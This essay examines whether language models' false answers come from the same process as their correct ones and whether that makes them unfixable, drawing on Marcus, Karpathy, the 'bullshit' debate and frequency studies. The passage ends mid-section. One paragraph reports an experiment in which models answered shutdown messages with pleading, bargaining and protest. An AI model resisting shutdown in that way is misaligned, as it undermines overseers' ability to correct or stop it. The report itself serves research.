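# Do language models' errors come from a different process than their correct answers, and does it matter for fixing them?

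## How a language model answers, and what counts as an error

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek are all built on such models. They answer questions on almost any subject, but some of their answers contain falsehoods, such as invented court precedents, wrong dates and references to papers that nobody wrote. Critics often argue that a model produces its true and false statements in the same way (the same-process claim), and that the false ones are therefore not faults that an engineer could find and repair (the unfixability inference). People on both sides use "error", "process" and "fixing" in more than one sense, and much of the disagreement depends on which sense they mean.

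### From a prompt to an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words, punctuation marks and fragments of words from a fixed list. Such a list has roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries, according to Aboulalaâ (2026) in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. Splitting text into tokens can make it harder for a model to count letters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time, though the word has only one. A model may receive that word as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so its input doesn't show each letter separately.

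Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token on the list and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. It stops when it picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed in the light of those before it:

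$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The generation procedure consists of this fixed computation and the choice of a token at each step. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) defines the result as a function that assigns every possible prompt a probability distribution over strings of text. An answer is one sample from the distribution for its prompt.

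The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that developers set by training. In pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probability. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the Kalai paper for general readers, points out that the text carries no labels for true and false. High probability therefore means that a passage is typical of the language, and Aboulalaâ warns against reading it as a sign that the passage is correct. Typical passages are often correct, though, because people write down the right capital of a country far more often than a wrong one.

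After pretraining, a model goes through further stages, together called post-training. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) distinguishes fine-tuning on smaller, more specialised datasets from alignment, in which developers adjust the model towards human preferences and safety requirements. Post-training changes the parameters and therefore the probabilities of different answers, including "I don't know", but the model still generates text through the same token-by-token loop. Models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer also use this loop, both for the steps and for the answer. Kalai and colleagues found that one such model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and arrived at one D.

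Suppose a model receives the words "The capital of Australia is" and computes a probability of 60% for Canberra, 35% for Sydney and 5% for everything else. (A good model would give Canberra a much higher probability.) It then picks an answer at random according to these probabilities. The first user gets "Canberra", which is right. A second user sends the same words, and the model computes the same probabilities but picks "Sydney". The two calls differed only in a random number. If a hundred users sent these words, about sixty would get the right capital.

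Developers can change the rule for choosing a token. Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable one, which here is Canberra. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the resulting text as boring and repetitive, and the output of purely random sampling as low in quality. A setting called temperature allows something in between. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. If "everything else" counts as a single token, a temperature of 0.5 raises Canberra from 60% to about 74% and lowers Sydney from 35% to about 25%. But none of these rules can correct the model's ranking of the candidates. If Sydney had the 60% and Canberra the 35%, greedy decoding would return the wrong city on every call. The random draw explains why a model errs on one call and not the next, but not why the model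 gave Sydney a probability of 35%.

Real models behave much like this. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that was asked which protein variant the drug sotorasib targets. Under identical instructions, it sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with a prompt that requested a date only if the model knew it. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

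### Errors and hallucinations

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible outputs into valid ones and errors. Errors may include misspellings and miscounted letters as well as false claims of fact. A hallucination is one kind of error, a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In the example above, "Sydney" is a hallucination, while the misspelling "Canbera" is another kind of error. "I don't know" is not an error, and neither is a false sentence in a short story the user asked for.

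*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "hallucination" back to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. It came to mean statements that are false about the world only later. The same answer can count as a hallucination under the older usage but not the newer one. For example, a model might read a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, reply that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true.

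Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who counts hallucinations should state their standard of truth, which part of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard, while a claim that nobody can settle counts as unknown. Their definition also distinguishes hallucinations from planning failures, which can occur even when a system has its facts right. Stating the standard matters in practice because a report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" may concern unsupported sentences in summaries, which would give little guidance on how often the same model will get a capital city wrong.

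Many people dislike the word "hallucination" because it ordinarily means a disorder of perception, and a language model answering from its parameters perceives nothing. Some prefer "confabulation", the psychologists' term for filling a gap in memory with invented detail. Farquhar and colleagues use it more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A model that occasionally says "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital is confabulating in this sense, but one that says it every time because its training text was full of that mistake is not. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* instead emphasizes the model's lack of sufficient knowledge to support an answer. Some philosophers prefer "bullshit", in the sense of speech produced without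 regard to its truth, and they apply the term to everything a model outputs, including what is true.

### What "process" can mean

If "process" means the generation procedure, then errors and correct answers trivially come from the same process. The procedure applies the same parameters, arithmetic and selection rule to any string of tokens, and it has no separate branch for producing falsehoods. Aboulalaâ adds that no term in the training objective refers to the world. All of this would be equally true of a model that gave Canberra a probability of 99.9%, so we can't infer from it how often a model errs.

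"Process" can also refer to learned mechanisms, the patterns of computation that form inside the model during training and are active on some inputs but not others. Perhaps a question about Australia activates a mechanism that links countries to their seats of government, while a question about an obscure territory activates only one that supplies plausible place names. True and false answers would then tend to come from different mechanisms, even though the generation procedure is the same. Or perhaps a single mechanism handles both questions and is less accurate on the second. The definition of a language model doesn't settle which is right, so researchers have to measure what happens inside the model.

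In the Australia example, both answers came from one computation that was complete before the draw, so the same mechanisms were active whether the user then read "Canberra" or "Sydney". Still, one mechanism may have raised Canberra's score and another, tied to the country's best-known city, Sydney's. The two calls diverge after the draw, when the chosen answer becomes part of the input for every later token. If that answer is "Sydney", the model may go on to add details that fit the wrong city.

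A third meaning concerns the cause in training, that is, why the parameters came to favour a given answer. Kalai and colleagues name several causes of error:

- A fact may be missing from the training text, or so rare there that the model cannot learn it. Birthdays follow no pattern from which a model could work out the date, and the authors build a statistical theory of hallucination partly on such cases.
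- The sources may be false, as when a model repeats a common misconception.
- The model may be a poor fit for the task, as in the counting of letters.
- Developers may reward guessing. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point and an admission of ignorance has none, so tuning a model to score well on such tests favours guessing.

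Farquhar and colleagues similarly distinguish between confabulations, errors learned from bad data, falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, and they consider using one name for all four unhelpful.

True and false answers sometimes share a cause in this sense. A model may repeat both a popular myth and a well-known fact because each appeared many times in the training text. A lucky guess at a birthday also has the same cause as an unlucky one. But a correct answer about Einstein's birthday, which appears in many texts, has a quite different cause from a wrong answer about the birthday of someone who appears in a single obituary. The division between right and wrong answers doesn't match the division between causes, so the same-process claim, read this way, has to be tested error by error.

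### What "fixing" can mean

Karen Emslie, writing in Communications of the ACM, describes efforts to "reduce—if not eliminate" hallucinations, and reports that some researchers see them as a bug to fix and others as a feature to accept. To eliminate errors, developers would have to bring the chance of a wrong answer to zero for every question a user might ask. Reducing them is a much smaller task, which could mean raising the probability of "Canberra" from 60% to, say, 95% when a user asks for Australia's capital.

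Another aim is abstention, where the model declines to answer when it would probably have been wrong. Developers may also leave the model's output alone and try to catch errors before they do harm, using a human reader, a search in a reliable source or a second program. Farquhar and colleagues' detection method draws several answers to one question, groups them by meaning and flags the question if the groups conflict. In the Australia example, ten draws would typically give Canberra about six times and Sydney three or four times, which would warn even someone who doesn't know the capital. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, explicitly states the goal as reducing risk through layers of safeguards, not eliminating it.

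Which of two models looks better can depend on whether the aim is to get more correct answers or to protect users who might act on false ones. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Its error rate was about two-thirds lower, although it gave slightly fewer correct answers. Among the questions each model did answer, the share answered correctly rose from about 24% to about 46%.

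A system can eliminate hallucinations by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers only what it can find in a database of questions and answers or work out with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is of little use to anyone whose question is not in the database. OpenAI can therefore say both that hallucinations are not inevitable and that accuracy will never reach 100%.

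Some critics argue that language models' errors can't be fixed because the same process produces both true and false statements. Their opponents agree that the process is the same but argue that developers can still make it more accurate. Others cite studies of the computations inside models to argue that errors have distinct internal causes, which researchers can identify and perhaps act on.

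## The case that one process makes errors permanent

Critics rarely set out the whole argument that errors are permanent, and its parts come from different people. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI, supplies most of them. Others come from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who was at OpenAI when he wrote about the subject, and from Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow. Put together, and partly in their own words, the argument about large language models (LLMs) runs as follows:

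1. Everything a model outputs, true or false, "comes from the same process of statistically reconstructing what words are likely", as Marcus puts it in *Humans versus Machines*.
2. No step in that process compares a statement with the world. Models, Marcus writes, "NEVER fact-check what they say".
3. So a model does nothing special when it gets something right. Hicks, Humphries and Slater write that "the very same process occurs when its outputs happen to be true".
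4. Better training text would not change this, because the process would produce some errors "even with perfect data", according to Marcus.
5. An error is therefore not a malfunction, and the model has no faulty part to repair. In a post that the software developer Willison (2023) reproduces, Karpathy wrote that an error may resemble a bug but is only the model "doing what it always does".
6. Errors will therefore last as long as people use language models, and only a different kind of system could get rid of them.

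Steps 1 to 3 are the same-process claim, and they are correct if "process" means the generation procedure. Step 4 is a reply to the hope that cleaner data will solve the problem, and it is plausible too. Suppose a developer trained a model only on true sentences, none of which gave a certain dentist's birthday. If a user asked for it, the model would still have to spread its probability over possible answers, and unless "I don't know" received most of it, the user would probably get a wrong date. Marcus connects this with generalisation, arguing that a model that can produce sentences absent from its training text can also produce false ones. Several impossibility proofs are attempts to make the point exact. The inference to the conclusion is weaker, because the error rate can vary even when no part of the process is faulty.

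### Karpathy and Marcus

In his December 2023 post, Karpathy called language models "dream machines". He wrote that a prompt starts the dream, the model's hazy recollection of its training documents shapes it, and the result is useful most of the time. People usually call the result a hallucination only when it is false. Karpathy used the word for all of a model's output, so his claim that hallucination is all these models do doesn't mean that they are always wrong. Neowin's *Bug or a feature?* reports that he called hallucination their greatest feature, and The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* gives the comparison with search engines behind that remark. A search engine can only return documents that already exist because it doesn't dream, whereas dreaming is all a language model does, which lets it write something new.

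Karpathy then wrote that assistants such as ChatGPT, which consist of a model and the software around it, do have a hallucination problem, "and we should fix it". He mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, as well as external tools, chains of verification, and comparing several answers for disagreements. He also mentioned decoding a model's uncertainty from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. That could work only if the activations carry some information about whether an answer is likely to be wrong. So Karpathy evidently didn't think that right and wrong answers must look alike inside the model just because one procedure generates both.

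Marcus is much less hopeful about the technology. His favourite example is a chatbot's false statement in 2023 that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. He returns to it in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, alongside a faulty AI-written biography of the actor Harry Shearer. Mind Matters' *Insights into why chatbots hallucinate, spewing false information* quotes his explanation that models "statistically mimic" the language people have used. In *Humans versus Machines*, which he wrote to reject comparisons with human error, he adds that models can't tell truth from falsehood, reason reliably or check their own work.

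"Incapable" seems too strong for models that write out intermediate steps. DeepSeek-R1 correctly counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" by spelling the word out first. Marcus could rightly reply that the spelling came from the same next-token loop as everything else, but the model still got the correct count.

Marcus has held a version of this view since long before chatbots. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Leah Hoffmann for Communications of the ACM, he described a 1998 experiment in which he trained small neural networks to return whatever number they received as input. He trained them only on even numbers written in binary, which all end in 0. The networks then handled some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed systematically on odd numbers, which end in 1. The same arithmetic produced right answers near the training examples and wrong ones further away, and Marcus thinks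 today's far larger models have the same weakness. The experiment illustrates the same-process claim well, but it is weaker evidence that errors are permanent, because training on some odd numbers as well would presumably have fixed that failure.

In another post, Marcus argues that hallucinations are "absolutely core to how LLMs work" because Gemini, Mistral, Llama and Grok all hallucinate, not just ChatGPT. If only ChatGPT did, he writes, people could tell themselves it was a bug. This is decent evidence that the problem isn't one company's mistake. But it doesn't show that the generation procedure is the cause, because the models probably share other things, including much of their training text and tuning for tests that reward guessing. Developers could change that tuning and keep the procedure.

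He wants an AI "structured differently", in which "facts are first-class citizens". He told Hoffmann that researchers should consider combining neural networks with classical AI, which works with explicit symbols and rules. He compared the two to a person's quick intuition and slower deliberation, and said that combining them might get researchers only part of the way. He was still advocating this combination in May 2025, when The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) reported his complaint that spending on language models leaves the alternatives short of money. He also dismissed fears that generative AI would eliminate white-collar jobs, because in too many of them "getting the right answer actually matters". In March 2026 he published a post, "The Mirage of Visual Understanding in Current Frontier Models", which Simanaitis (2026), in *A.I.'s Mirage Reasoning*,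 takes to describe another form of hallucination.

### Indifference to truth

Hicks, Humphries and Slater reach the same-process claim through the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which distinguishes bullshitters from liars. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true and hides that indifference. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt notes that bullshit "need not be false". A student who bluffs through an exam question is still bluffing if he happens to write down the right answer.

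"ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024) defines bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. The bullshit is hard if the speaker means to mislead the audience about what he is up to, and soft if he does not. The paper argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey the truth. If it has some, they must reflect its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing text. Either way, it is indifferent to truth, even when its output is correct. The paper argues more tentatively that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, because that claim depends on disputed views about what counts as an intention.

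"ChatGPT is bullshit" acknowledges that a rock is also indifferent to truth, but answers that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like a series of assertions. The paper also accepts that a bullshitter can do better than chance. People write more true sentences than false ones, so a program that imitates them will often output true sentences. The argument doesn't limit how often, so a model could be wrong once in a million answers and still meet the paper's definition of soft bullshit.

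The philosophers doubt some of the remedies, such as connecting a model to a database. The model has to turn the user's question into a query, which it generates by predicting tokens, like all its output, so the query may be wrong. It may also make mistakes when it puts the result into words. The philosophers cite tests of ChatGPT connected to Wolfram Alpha, a program for mathematics, which made it moderately better at simple problems but left it making regular mistakes. They describe attempts of this kind as having failed. That is fair if the aim was to eliminate errors, but not if it was to lower the error rate. Their evidence also comes from the systems of 2023.

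Other philosophers soon objected. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, an essay on a Springer Nature website, argues that Frankfurt's concept applies only to agents and that ChatGPT isn't one. The definition of soft bullshit partly meets this objection, since it requires only a lack of concern for the truth. But a kitchen scale also lacks concern for the truth, and cooks trust it because its readings are nearly always right. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that engineers design a scale to measure weight but a language model to sound convincing.

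Whether that reply works depends on what developers train their models to do. David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) point out that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. *Output first*, slides for a talk by Wyatt, a philosopher at the University of Waikato, lists this as one of three reasons Gunkel and Coghlan give for judging outputs by their own features. Another is that comparing a model with a human bullshitter treats it too much like a person, because the human could care about the truth and doesn't, while it is highly contentious whether a model could care about anything. The third is that the word "bullshit" should pick out only some outputs, and the Glasgow definition applies to all of them.

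Wyatt illustrates the last point with two cases. He asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on theories of truth, and it lists five that don't exist. Then he asks Claude for a harsh referee's report on his own draft, and the report points out flaws he had missed. On the Glasgow account, both outputs are bullshit. Gunkel and Coghlan can say that the list is bullshit, because it is fabricated, and that the report isn't. Wyatt concedes that their reasons aren't decisive and that a more refined process-based account might handle such cases.

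Wyatt then offers his own definitions. An assertion offered as a contribution to some inquiry is bullshit if it advances none of the inquiry's aims, and a system is bullshitting if it is carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. Because the second definition depends on a rate, o4-mini would count as bullshitting on the SimpleQA test, where it got 75% of the questions wrong, but a model with the same generation procedure that got 10% wrong would not. Someone who accepts these definitions can therefore agree that all outputs come from one process and still say that training stopped a model from being a bullshitter.

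Two other replies ask whether the accusation is useful. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, asks when it is a good idea to call bullshit on an AI program, and says anyone who does so must understand both how the programs work and what bullshit is. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that Tigard, Gunkel and Coghlan at best partly address the Glasgow argument on its own terms. He argues that the Glasgow argument has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims, and that its rhetoric does harm in universities by undermining efforts to reduce the damage from AI. In a shorter article, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), he asks for memorable names for specific kinds of bad output instead of a verdict on everything. A name for invented references can prompt users to check the references, but a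 word that applies to everything a model outputs doesn't help them decide which parts to check.

### Designed to hallucinate

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, argue that the shared process lies in the transformer, the type of neural network behind most of today's leading language models. They name four features that push a model towards fluent text whether or not it is true. The model generates one token after another and, they argue, must always continue. Self-attention, which weighs each token against the others, relates words only to other words and favours text that fits what came before. Training rewards resemblance to human writing. Fine-tuning then rewards complete, polished answers and penalises refusals.

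Their explanation of why this leads to falsehood draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought that people understand things from within a world where time passes, objects have uses and some outcomes matter to them. A model has only the traces that such a life leaves in text. Ackermann and Emanuilov call its network of associations "flat" because nothing in it rules out a continuation that fits the theme but couldn't happen. Their example is a prompt that says Aristotle learned important lessons from Galileo and asks how this influenced his philosophy. A model may write a fluent account of the influence, although Aristotle died almost nineteen centuries before Galileo was born. The same model often gives the right dates when asked when each man lived.

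The authors respond to the objection that models are often right. They argue that text contains many traces of time, cause and social life, so a model can produce a correct continuation when the prompt activates the right associations. The same sort of prompt may produce a falsehood on another occasion. They conclude that "success and failure emerge from the same mechanism of coherence without grounding".

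The conclusion may not follow. The random draw alone can make a model alternate between Canberra and Sydney, whether one learned mechanism or several produced the percentages, so we can't infer from the alternation which is true. Their treatment of Aristotle even supports the opposite conclusion. They explain the correct dates by suggesting that a direct question steers the model into a "factual subspace" where chronology matters, while the question about influence steers it elsewhere. If so, the right and wrong answers come from different learned mechanisms in one network.

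The claim that a model cannot decline to answer is also doubtful. A transformer has to output tokens, but those tokens can be "I don't know", and gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of the SimpleQA questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov themselves list the penalty on refusals among the causes of hallucination. They recommend research on training that rewards a model for withholding an answer, and developers can change what they reward without replacing the transformer.

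Their evidence is thin for such a general thesis. It includes seven outputs from GPT-4, each matched to one of Heidegger's categories. In one, the prompt puts a flashlight in a drawer and batteries on a shelf, but GPT-4 places the flashlight on the shelf. Seven examples can illustrate a theory but can't show how often such errors occur or whether they cluster where the theory predicts. The authors themselves call for systematic benchmarks.

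They also tested twelve models on three versions of a message about being shut down: a plain one, one preceded by a fictional history of reasoning, and one with a reminder that the model has no self or goals. Each model received each version ten times, and a program scored the 360 outputs for pleading, bargaining, protest and similar language. The fictional history increased such language in ten of the twelve models, and the reminder reduced it in most. This suggests that context can draw out talk of self-preservation, but the experiment didn't compare true statements with false ones, so it isn't evidence about whether the two share a mechanism.

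Ackermann and Emanuilov think current leading models are less likely than earlier ones to get the Aristotle prompt wrong. They credit reinforcement learning and "scaffolding", their term for the retrieval systems, tools and prompting strategies that developers add around a model. But they think these methods mask hallucination without resolving it, and that the problem returns wherever a prompt goes beyond what the methods cover. In their view, factual errors may become rarer while errors about time, mood or a character's situation remain. They want new architectures that can verify, defer or abstain, with constraints such as temporal order and causal regularity built in.

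### Who concludes that errors are permanent

Some people predict permanent errors from other premises. In the blog post *It HAS to hallucinate*, Mishra (2024), an education scholar at Arizona State University, rejects the idea that today's models merely predict words. He thinks they form something like concepts. Because concepts leave out detail, he infers that models "will, by necessity, hallucinate" and that guardrails won't prevent it. For support he quotes the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora, who said of a model that "it has to hallucinate". But Arora meant in that passage that models write things nobody has written before, and he said that his research offered no insight into their accuracy. Text can be both new and accurate, so Arora's remark doesn't imply that models must make errors.

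The technology executive Amr Awadallah told the New York Times that models "will always hallucinate". Metz and Weise (2025), in *A.I. Hallucinations Are Getting Worse*, explain that the systems rely on probabilities instead of strict rules set by engineers and so make "a certain number of mistakes". That number could be large or small. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) likewise calls hallucinations a foundational feature and says some researchers believe nobody will ever fully fix them. It also reports that AI companies could do more to limit hallucinations but are prioritizing speed and scale.

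Karpathy says that errors and correct answers come from the same process, but he rejects the inference that errors therefore can't be fixed, at least for assistants. Hicks, Humphries and Slater also say the process is the same, and they doubt several remedies, but they don't argue that no remedy could work. Marcus does infer that the errors can't be fixed in current language models, and Ackermann and Emanuilov infer the same about transformers in general. All three expect that a system built differently could do better.

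Karpathy and Marcus may disagree partly because they count different things as the system. Suppose a company connects a language model to a database of verified facts and adds a program that checks every answer against the database and blocks the ones that fail. Karpathy could say the company has fixed the assistant's hallucination problem. Marcus could call the assistant a first step towards the hybrid he has been asking for, and say that the language model inside it is as unreliable as before.

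## The case that one process can still be made more accurate

Suppose Marcus and the Glasgow philosophers are right that one procedure produces a language model's true and false statements alike. It follows that the false ones aren't malfunctions in the way that a snapped fan belt is. It doesn't follow that they can't become rarer. To get from "same process" to "can't be fixed", a critic has to add a premise, and there are four obvious candidates:

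- An engineer can only repair a system by finding its faulty part.
- The process is insensitive to truth, so nothing developers do to it will bring its output closer to the facts.
- The process has an error floor that is too high to accept.
- Nothing in the system can tell right answers from wrong ones, so it can't withhold or flag the wrong ones.

Critics tend to leave this premise unstated, and the premise they need depends on what they mean by fixing. Ackermann and Emanuilov call hallucination "not a patchable error", by which they mean that nobody can eliminate errors on every subject a user might raise. The claim that nobody can even lower the error rate requires a much stronger premise.

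### A formula with no faulty part

A researcher wants to know the average height of adults in a large country, where heights have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. She measures 25 people chosen at random, adds up their heights and divides by 25. Sometimes the 25 are a fair mix and her estimate is within a few millimetres of the truth. Sometimes she happens to pick several very tall people and it is 4 centimetres too high. She uses the same formula both times, and no step in it compares the result with the real average, which she doesn't know. Statisticians describe the typical size of her error with the standard error, where n is the number of people she measures:

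$$\text{standard error}=\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 25 people, the standard error is 10/5, or 2 centimetres, and about 95% of estimates fall within 4 centimetres of the real average. With 2,500 people, it is 10/50, or 0.2 centimetres, and about 95% fall within 0.4 centimetres. Taking a hundred times as many measurements makes the typical error ten times smaller, but only measuring the whole population would bring it to zero.

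Nearly everything the critics say about language models is also true of this formula. Good and bad estimates come from one process, nothing checks the answer, errors occur even when every measurement is perfect, and there is no broken part. Yet the researcher can make her error as small as her time and budget allow. So the premise that only a faulty part can be repaired is false, unless "repair" means replacing a part. If it does, the premise is true by definition, but the difference between repairing an estimate and improving it doesn't matter to someone who needs to know the average height.

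*From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2025) gives a more careful version of the worry. Rathkopf writes that in a traditional scientific model, researchers can often trace a wrong output to a specific parameter and correct it there. In a neural network it is unclear whether single parameters represent anything, so finding an error doesn't lead directly to a better model. This is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to correct one falsehood, such as the claim that Marcus owns a chicken. But the researcher can't trace her error to any one of the 25 people either, and she can still measure more people.

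The comparison is too favorable to language models in one respect. The researcher sampled people at random, so she could expect more data to bring her estimate closer to the real average. If she had recruited everyone from basketball clubs, 2,500 measurements would have given her a very precise wrong answer. A language model's accuracy likewise depends a lot on how closely its training text matches the facts.

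### Whether accuracy follows the facts

A language model is insensitive to truth in the sense that nothing in its generation procedure compares a sentence with the world. "Insensitive to truth" could also mean that the model's accuracy doesn't depend on anything connected with the facts, and only that claim would support the conclusion that its errors can't be fixed.

If Australia moved its capital to Melbourne tomorrow, existing models would still give Canberra most of the probability. Models trained on what people then wrote about the move would favor Melbourne. So a model's answers depend on the facts, through the people who write about them. This probably works better for facts that people mention often and agree about.

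Frequency is easiest to study in models whose training text is public, because researchers can count how often a fact appears in it. *NanoKnow* (2026) did this for nanochat, a small open model. Nanochat was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in more than fifty training documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that OLMo, another open model, recalled it correctly. The wording of a question matters too. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia-12B was more accurate when its training text mentioned the subject of a question more often, and also when the name used in the question appeared more often in that text.

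Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked at many more models. They asked 38 of them for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and a verification program looked up every reference in scholarly databases. Each reference received a score between 0 and 1 that combined whether it was real with whether it was relevant. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. In 37 of the 38 models, scores tended to be higher on topics with more literature. For 16 models of known size, the team fitted this formula:

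$$\text{quality}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S+\text{constant}$$

Here P is the model's number of parameters and S is the number of published works on the topic. Making a model ten times larger raises z by 1.48, and a topic with ten times as much literature raises it by 0.46. As z grows, quality gets closer to 1 without reaching it, rather as the researcher's error gets closer to zero. (The team chose a curve with this shape, so it isn't evidence that perfection is impossible.)

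Accuracy improved greatly with model size. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, 30% of the references passed every check and 42% could not be confirmed at all. With the 405-billion-parameter version, 72% passed and 13% could not be confirmed. Many of the remaining references were to real papers with some detail wrong, such as the year or a co-author. A 1-billion-parameter Llama gave nine references on political science, eight of which were the same book with different publication years.

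The study is correlational. The team had no access to the models' training text, so it used the number of published works as a stand-in. Larger models may also have had better training data. Size and topic together account for about 60% of the variation in scores. One author co-founded the verification service, but the other four ran the comparison with human raters, in which the program never marked a fabricated reference as real.

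Experiments that directly control how often facts appear in training support the same conclusion. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models on true film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Such a model picks each item based only on the one before it, so it can join the start of one record to the end of another and describe a film that nobody made. Miao and Kearns kept the generation procedure and the size of the training set the same, and varied the share of records that appeared only once. Almost none of the output was false when every record appeared more than once, but about half was false when every record appeared only once.

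Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned larger models on synthetic biographies and repeated 5% of the training examples ten times. Doing this in the last stage of training cut T5-Small's false statements by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, the cut was only 8–10% and required repeating the examples in the first stage. Repeating them late made those models hallucinate more. Miao and Kearns think repetition works by concentrating probability on facts a model has learned well. Part of the gain may therefore come from generating familiar facts more often, not from knowing more facts.

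*From Architecture to Output* (2026) did the reverse, changing the process while keeping the training text the same. It compared Pythia, a transformer, with Mamba, a model without attention. On 200 questions about obscure facts, the 2.8-billion-parameter version of each answered 3 correctly, and both gave false answers to the same 182. This is some evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that self-attention is one of the causes of hallucination. Attention did affect another kind of error. When a passage in the prompt contained a planted falsehood, the transformers were more likely than the Mamba models to repeat it, even on questions that both could otherwise answer correctly.

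### When the text agrees on a falsehood

A popular misconception may appear in training data more often than its correction. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the case where truth and falsehood are equally common. He trained small transformers on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution as much probability as it gave, in total, to all the wrong solutions his program could generate.

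When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters ranked the correct solution above the false one in 59% of pairs. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it did so in about 49%, which is roughly chance. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, the figures were about 55–57% with random errors and 50% with a consistent rule. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model ranked the false solution higher in 72% of pairs, and when it supplied 80%, the figure rose to 90%. Krestnikov's explanation is that a model can't predict a random error from the problem, but it can learn a consistent rule, even a false one.

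The advantage for the truth is modest, and smaller models didn't show it on his main set of problems. He also couldn't explain one exception, in which models favored the correct solution over a consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication. The work is a single-author preprint on models far smaller than commercial ones. If the result carries over to ordinary facts, different wrong dates for a battle should do less harm than a single wrong date that every website has copied.

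Real training text contains some inconsistency. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. The estimate doesn't show how many errors agree with each other. Those errors would worry Krestnikov most, because more text from the same sources would only reinforce them. The researcher at the basketball club has the same problem, and the remedy in both cases is to get different data.

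Common associations can also override facts that a model has. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) points out that frequency explains which facts a model is likely to recall, but not why it picks the wrong person from a detailed description after correctly answering simpler questions about the same facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this by writing descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, then adding a fact that ruled one out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of leading models, and many errors remained even where the model had correctly answered a separate question about the relevant facts.

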